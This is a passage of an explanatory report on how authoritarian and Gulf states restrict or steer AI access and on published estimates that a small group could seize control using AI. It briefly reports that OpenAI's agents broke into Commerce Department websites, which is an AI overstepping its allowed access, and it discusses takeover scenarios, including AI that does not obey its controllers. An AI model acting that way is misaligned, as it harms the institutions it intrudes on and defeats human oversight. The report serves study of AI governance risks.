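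The industry seems to have got some of what it wanted. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that officials had asked companies whether to bar foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced Chinese-designed chips. Under the October draft, manufacturing these chips abroad instead qualifies for measures such as automatic licensing.

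One requirement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Companies must now register before they transfer any listed technology abroad or license it for use there. Officials can see from the registrations what is leaving the country, but registration isn't a licence, and they have no stated power to refuse it. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered to release models openly and license them overseas.

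The public consultation closed on 15 November, and the duty to register lasts until a revised catalogue takes effect. The thresholds above come from the draft. The ministries have changed such drafts before, and the process has been slow. Hogan Lovells' *2024-2025 Global AI Trends Guide* notes that they published one draft in December 2022 and adopted the final version, with further revisions, almost a year later. Their next revision took about six months, from January to July 2025.

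The draft export rule would not take a model away from anyone in China, but it could affect Chinese users indirectly, because a developer that publishes its weights releases them to people in China and abroad at the same time. If officials stopped granting export licences automatically, a developer might keep its weights private. Chinese users would still have the app, but they would lose the only kind of model they can run without an operator recording their questions.

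### Iran's white SIM cards

Iran has gone much further than China towards tiered access, though to the internet as a whole rather than to AI. The state blocks most large foreign platforms, and ordinary Iranians reach them through virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise where a user is. Some officials, journalists and other well-connected people have "white" SIM cards, which give their phones unfiltered internet access. In November 2025 the social network X began to show which country its users were connecting from. This revealed that several Iranian politicians and government supporters were posting directly from Iran, where X is illegal for everyone else.

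Iran's top internet policy body had approved a more formal version that July, with better connections for certain businesses and professions. The state can also cut nearly everyone off, as it did during the war with Israel in June 2025 and again in January 2026, when protests spread across the country.

Because most people use frontier models online, a tiered internet also produces tiered access to AI. But OpenAI and other American developers don't serve Iran, partly because of US sanctions, so even an official whose white SIM card provides an unfiltered connection needs a VPN to open ChatGPT. The card is more useful for services that accept Iranian users, such as DeepSeek, and would be most useful during a shutdown, when other people can't get online at all. Iranian officials presented a prototype of a national AI platform in March 2025 and said it would keep working without the international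 internet. If they finish it, they could cut the country off from the international internet and still provide a chatbot to the people whose work they want to continue.

### Russia and North Korea

Russians can freely use domestic chatbots such as Sber's GigaChat and Yandex's Alice. As in China, OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in Russia, so the government has had little need to ban them. Even so, in March 2026 the digital ministry published a draft AI law that would let officials restrict or ban foreign models.

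Since September 2025, Russians have also risked a fine for deliberately searching for material on the state's list of extremist content. The authorities often switch off mobile internet in whole regions, saying that Ukrainian drones use it to navigate. During these shutdowns, phones can still open a "white list" of approved services, including government websites, Yandex and the state-backed messenger Max. The shutdowns therefore cut mobile users off from foreign AI models, though people who use approved services may not notice.

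North Korea comes closest to denying people access altogether. Most people with a computer or phone can reach only a domestic network, and perhaps a few thousand have access to the global internet. Smuggling in a model would not help much. Security researchers who took apart a North Korean tablet in 2016 found that it would not open files without a government signature. A phone that the BBC examined in 2025 took a screenshot every five minutes and stored it where the user could not delete it.

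People who work for the North Korean state use frontier models. A state broadcaster's video from February 2025 appeared to show a researcher at Kim Il Sung University using ChatGPT. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American companies under false identities. They relied on it to write code and correspond in English, and their wages went to a government under sanctions. This is a crude form of exclusive access, in which the state gives a few people access to a foreign model so that they can earn money for it and denies access to everyone else.

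North Korea isolated itself long before AI chatbots existed, so it is weak evidence that AI makes rulers more restrictive. But it does show that a government can give AI to useful workers and keep it from everyone else if it accepts that the country will stay very poor.

### The Gulf monarchies

Gulf rulers face no competitive elections, and their oil income might let them ignore their people's productivity, yet they have encouraged almost everyone to use AI. Microsoft estimated that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used AI in the second half of 2025, the highest share in the world. In the 2025–26 school year, state schools there began teaching AI to all age groups from kindergarten up. A government research institute in Abu Dhabi has published the weights of its Falcon models since 2023.

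Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, an AI company that released an Arabic chatbot in August 2025. Saudis can also use ChatGPT.

These governments direct AI mostly by owning and financing it. They hold stakes in developers, build the data centres and decide which foreign companies may take part. They also punish people for speech. In 2022 a Saudi court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student, to 34 years in prison for her posts on Twitter. Later rulings shortened the sentence, and she left prison in 2025. A government that can do this has less reason to worry about what a chatbot tells users, because people who fear punishment may not act on what they learn.

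The Gulf states are a problem for the incentive argument, which implies that rulers with so much oil revenue would restrict access more than they do. One reason may be that people's work in these countries is still very valuable, and the rulers want it to replace oil one day. Most workers in the UAE are also foreigners whom the government can deport, so it may fear their organising less than it would if they were citizens.

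### Do restrictions work?

Chinese censorship can limit what people read even when they have a way around it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang recruited about 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave a random group 18 months of free access to the uncensored internet. Nearly half of that group never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

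Newsletters and quizzes also temporarily encouraged some of the students to read foreign news, with small payments for quiz answers that they could find in the foreign press. These students began reading foreign news and continued after the encouragement stopped. They learned more about events that the government had censored, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about the economy. So the students had ignored foreign news because they didn't expect it to be worth reading, and many changed their minds after trying it.

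Informed students spread the news to few others. A student was about 13 percentage points more likely to know about a censored event if a roommate had been reading about it. At that rate, if 100 informed students each had one uninformed roommate, about 13 of the roommates would learn of the event, and those 13 would inform about two more people. Chen and Yang concluded that Chinese censorship could survive even if many more people got around it.

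AI might weaken this result. The students had to decide to visit a foreign newspaper, whereas someone who asks an uncensored chatbot about house prices might learn about a banking scandal without looking for it. The experiment ended in 2017, before such tools existed, and covered students at selective universities. Nobody has yet run a similar experiment with language models.

People try much harder to get a tool that helps them at work. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for signs of ChatGPT use in scientific papers from countries where OpenAI does not offer it, including China and Russia. They took abstracts written before ChatGPT's release, had the model polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart by their vocabulary, since early versions of ChatGPT often used words such as "delve". They then ran the classifier on papers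 that scientists had posted online before peer review.

By August 2023, about 12.6% of the papers showed signs of ChatGPT, and use was 7.7% higher in the restricted countries than elsewhere. The gap appeared before China's first major chatbot was widely available, so a domestic substitute can't explain it. Scientists whose first language isn't English have more use for a tool that polishes their writing, and the gap might have been even larger without the restrictions. Bao and colleagues checked for the effect of language by comparing Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and again found more use in the restricted countries.

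The result is striking, but it covers only scientists, who are unusually good at getting around restrictions because they often have foreign co-authors, university connections and colleagues who can recommend a VPN. It doesn't show that a factory worker in Henan can reach ChatGPT as easily as a physicist in Shanghai. A classifier based on vocabulary can also mistake the writing of people who have read a lot of ChatGPT's prose for text that ChatGPT wrote.

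A brief ban in a democracy gives a better idea of how much harm such restrictions do. Italy's privacy regulator made OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT at the end of March 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered, while Italians' use of tools for evading blocks rose. The ban delayed skilled people by a couple of days, though Italy does not punish anyone for using a VPN.

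Together, these studies suggest that a government can keep political material from most people fairly easily, but will struggle to keep a useful tool from skilled workers who know that it exists. That favours the Chinese approach, because a good domestic chatbot removes most people's reason to evade the block, and those who never learn to use a VPN for work won't have one when they want to read the news. Microsoft's data from early 2026 showed DeepSeek doing especially well in Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, where American companies restrict or refuse service. People there get a capable model for free, often with China's political filter.

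### Security or self-protection?

The table applies the test for telling security limits from regime protection to the main cases.

| Restriction | Who is exempt | Does it end? | Do opponents get equal access? | Purpose that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's chatbot filters | Research and companies' internal use | No end date | Only to the censored version | Regime protection on political subjects |
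| China's draft export catalogue | Foreigners who use the models online | No end date, though officials promise updates | It doesn't restrict anyone's use within China | Security and industrial advantage |
| Iran's tiered internet | Officials, approved professions and people with connections | No end date | No | Regime protection |
| Russia's mobile shutdowns | Approved services, not particular people | They come and go by region | Only to approved services | Mixed |
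| North Korea's closed network | People doing the state's work | No end date | No | Regime protection |

Russia's shutdowns are hard to classify because the drone threat is real and some drones have used mobile networks. But the drones can't explain why an approved messenger stays available when a foreign one doesn't, since both need the same mobile signal. The white list also gives people a daily reason to move to services the state can monitor.

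China's export catalogue looks more like an industrial policy than an attempt to protect the Communist Party from its citizens. Almost a third of the new items are solar technologies, which are no use for organising protests. A Chinese trade scholar says in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, that the catalogue helps to stop other countries from "cherry-picking" advanced technology. The catalogue's ban on exporting AI that writes malware also has an obvious security purpose.

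The American measures of 2026 restricted Americans more than China's draft would restrict Chinese people. Americans, too, lost access to Fable under the June order, and a week after Fable returned, Mythos was still available only to some trusted American organisations. The restriction thesis predicts this kind of tiered domestic access to a frontier model in an authoritarian state. The security purpose was more believable than Iran's, since Mythos was unusually good at hacking and most of the public could use nearly everything else. No similar arrangement for a frontier model is publicly known in China, though one would be easier to hide there.

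## Estimates of who would end up in control

Officials, company leaders and owners of capital each have some power over AI today. A few researchers have estimated how likely it is that one person or a small group will end up with nearly all of it. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an article for the newsletter of Forethought, the research group that studied AI-enabled coups, is one attempt to divide this risk by route. The article, written under a pseudonym, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%.

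### What the 23% assumes

The 23% estimate applies only if superintelligence arrives this century and developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who doubts either condition should give this outcome a lower probability. For example, a reader who gives superintelligence this century a 70% chance, and alignment a 50% chance if it arrives, would give both together a 35% chance and this outcome about 8% (23% of 35%). The estimate doesn't cover the other 65% of cases. A small group might still take over in some of them, but without superintelligence or with AI that it couldn't rely on.

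The limit of 25 people is fairly arbitrary. A world run by the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo chosen in 2022, which had 24 members, would count, but one run by the Politburo chosen in 2017, which had 25, would not.

nonplus built the estimate partly from gut feeling and partly from a simple model, but the inputs to the model were also gut feelings, about narrower questions. Breaking a big question into small ones is sensible, because it is easier to judge whether a government would notice a plot than to judge the fate of humanity in one go. It also shows other people where they disagree. But it doesn't add any evidence, and small differences in the inputs can make a big difference to the answer. Imagine a plotter who has to get past four obstacles. If the chance of getting past each one is 70%, the chance of success is about 24%. At 60% it would be 13%, and at 80% it would be 41%. Few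 people could say with confidence which of these inputs is right.

Such a model is also wrong if it treats the obstacles as independent, because they tend to fail together. A government that doesn't notice a plot will probably be slow to stop it too, so a plotter who gets past the first obstacle has a better chance at the second. Multiplying the chances estimated for each obstacle on its own would then underestimate the danger. nonplus describes the ranges around the estimates as wide.

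### Heads of government and company leaders

Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are:

- An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI.
- The head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company.

In the first route, the ruler already controls the police and the courts and needs better AI than other countries have. That is a considerable obstacle at the moment, because Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average and Chinese companies own only about a twentieth of the world's AI computing power. But if an autocracy did get ahead, few people at home could stop its ruler from using the lead.

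In the second route, a leader whom courts, voters and a legislature can still restrain allies with an AI company. The alliance is dangerous because the company has the AI and the people who can train it, and the head of government can call off the officials who would otherwise intervene. Judges, rival companies and the developer's own staff would still be obstacles, but they would have to recognise what was happening, and the arrangement might look like ordinary cooperation on national security.

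Routes that involve only an AI company leader add up to about 8%. nonplus keeps this figure low mainly because the company's home government could notice the company's growing power and intervene. The American government showed in June 2026 that it could intervene, when one letter was enough to take Fable off the market. Its ability to notice in time is more doubtful, because developers can decline to show officials a new model, and an independent lab, rather than the government, found that OpenAI's agents had broken into Commerce Department websites.

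In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) gives a reason to think that even the means might disappear. She notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, but if AI greatly speeds up AI research, those few months could become an enormous gap in ability. For example, if some measure of ability doubles every year, a three-month lead makes the leader's system about 19% better. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the system eight times as good.

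Police and soldiers might then have to rely on that company's AI for protection, including protection from the company. Or the company might keep the AI to itself and use it to design weapons that could threaten the US military. Cotra doesn't give a probability for either scenario, and the argument depends on very fast progress. The 8% estimate assumes that the government stays stronger than the company, so anyone who expects such fast progress should probably raise it. Linch, a reader of the essay, thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, which would move the risk back to heads of government. These estimates therefore depend heavily on how fast AI improves and how early officials can see what is happening inside the companies.

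### A company chief as dictator

Alex Kastner (2025), writing for the AI Futures Project in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, reports that members of the forecasting group, known for the scenario *AI 2027*, put the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%. The only stated condition is that AI systems don't themselves take over. The chance would be higher if it included small groups as well as individuals.

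The 8% for company leaders falls inside this range, but the two estimates cover different outcomes. A chief executive who shared power with ten colleagues would count towards the 8% but not towards the 2% to 20%. The conditions differ too. AI might fail to take over because developers had solved alignment or because nobody had built a system capable of taking over, and only the first case fits the conditions behind the 8%.

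The range shows how much the guesses vary within one team, not the margin of error around a single estimate. The highest guess is ten times the lowest, even though the team's members work together and have presumably heard each other's arguments.

### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a much larger group, 272 experts, about 24 AI risks in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds. Between the three rounds, the experts could read each other's ratings and reasons and change their own answers. The method is meant to clear up misunderstandings without letting the most senior participant dominate.

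The experts rated how much harm each risk in their own field would do by late 2030, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a similar scale, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts gave each risk one rating assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were, and another assuming that they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

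Centralisation of power ranked fourth for severity, with an average score of 3.47, but the three risks above it tied at 3.49, so its exact rank means little. The experts estimated an 18% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm if nothing changed, and an 11% chance with precautions. They expected precautions to reduce the risk from reckless competition between developers by more, from 16.6% to 7%. One expert called centralisation of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that build AI are often the ones best placed to gain from it.

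People who specialise in a danger may overrate it. Another question reduces this bias because all the experts, whatever their field, chose the three risks that worried them most. Centralisation of power came second, behind weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), though only 23.5% of the experts chose it.

The full name of the risk was "Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits", and its description mentioned both access to powerful AI and ownership of it. An expert could therefore give it a high score while expecting nothing worse than a few companies getting very rich, so these answers don't show that the experts expect a dictatorship. The $100 billion threshold for financial loss is also low for an industry of this size, at about an eighth of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend on computing power.

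For nearly all the risks, the experts gave developers and governments the most responsibility for prevention. For the risk of centralisation of power, their answer would mean relying on the two groups most likely to end up with that power.

### Why the figures can't be compared directly

| Estimate | What would happen | Conditions | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| nonplus, all routes | Fewer than 25 people control humanity's future | Superintelligence this century, and AI that obeys its controllers | About 23% |
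| nonplus, company leaders only | The same, without a head of government | The same | About 8% |
| AI Futures Project | One chief executive becomes dictator | AI does not take over | 2% to 20% |
| Saeri and colleagues, no new precautions | Catastrophic harm from centralised power or unfairly shared benefits | By late 2030 | 18% |
| Saeri and colleagues, with precautions | The same | By late 2030 | 11% |

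The 18% and the 23% cover very different periods. If the experts' 18% applied to each five-year period until 2100, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be about 95%. The experts must have been thinking of something much milder than 25 people controlling the future.

Definitions can change an estimate by a factor of a hundred or more. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. One reason is that at least one tournament counted only events that killed 800 million people. The size of the territory seized also matters. Forethought's report on coups is mainly about seizing one country, which should be more likely than seizing the world, although the report suggests that a coup in the leading AI country might be the best first step towards world domination.

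None of the estimates is based on counting past cases, because there are none. The experts' average estimate of 18% has a 95% confidence interval of 12.1% to 24.8%. The interval shows roughly how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts, but it doesn't account for the possibility that all of them could be wrong in the same direction.

The usual way to judge a forecaster is to check many of their forecasts. If someone gives 100 events a 23% chance each, about 23 should happen. But the future of humanity will have only one outcome, which won't be known for decades. If the conditions are met and no small group takes over, someone who had said 5% will have given that result a 95% chance, while nonplus will have given it 77%. The result would therefore be only about 1.2 times as likely under the sceptic's forecast as under nonplus's. If AI turned out not to obey anyone,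 the 23% forecast would never be tested. The experts' forecasts only run to 2030, but even then people could disagree about whether centralised power had caused a particular disaster.

The estimates aren't independent either. The essay on company chiefs drew heavily on Forethought's coup report, and all three of the report's writers commented on the essay. The 8% comes from an article in Forethought's own newsletter. If the report left out something important, both estimates could easily be wrong for the same reason.

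The estimates are probably more useful for comparing routes to control than for their totals. Someone who is too pessimistic overall may still be right that a head of government is more dangerous than a company chief, because the pessimism affects both figures. But that ranking rests largely on the claim that governments can notice and stop a company in time, and it would change if they could not.

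### Wealth as a separate route

None of these figures is the probability that rich people take control because they are rich, and the 23% estimate leaves little room for that outcome. More than half of that risk, or at least 11.5 percentage points, involves a head of government, and another 8 points involve only company leaders. If these routes don't overlap, at most 3.5 points remain for everyone else, including generals, spy chiefs and billionaires.

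This is some evidence that money alone would not be enough to take control. People who think about how a few individuals could take over the world seem to consider command of a government or a company more useful than a fortune. That is consistent with the difficulty rich outsiders would have using AI systems that nobody will sell them.

But the question about 25 people was unlikely to measure the power of wealth. If 10,000 rich families jointly decided everything important, the answer would be that no small group had taken control. Stead and Hobbs use a broader definition, which a developer could meet through economic dominance, so estimates based on it would give wealth a larger role.

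Wealth can also help people gain control through the other routes. A president who took office with a billionaire's help, and then seized power with a company's AI, would still count as a head of government. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process in which companies use their economic power to influence policy and public opinion, which brings them more wealth and influence. Nobody has to plan a takeover for this to happen. Hadshar describes a similar scenario in which a small group rules while elections still function, and in the interview with 80,000 Hours she called the group "oligarchs". Neither account includes a probability.

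A forecaster could measure the effect of wealth by estimating how much less likely the other routes would be without it. Suppose an alliance between a president and an AI company had a 6% chance of succeeding, and strict limits on political spending would reduce this to 4%. Private money would then account for two percentage points of the risk, even though the forecast didn't list wealth as a separate route.

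Some remedies for the other routes could make money more important. Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally to anyone who wants it. That would end a chief executive's exclusive access, but it would also let the very rich buy the best AI and run far more copies of it than most other customers could afford.
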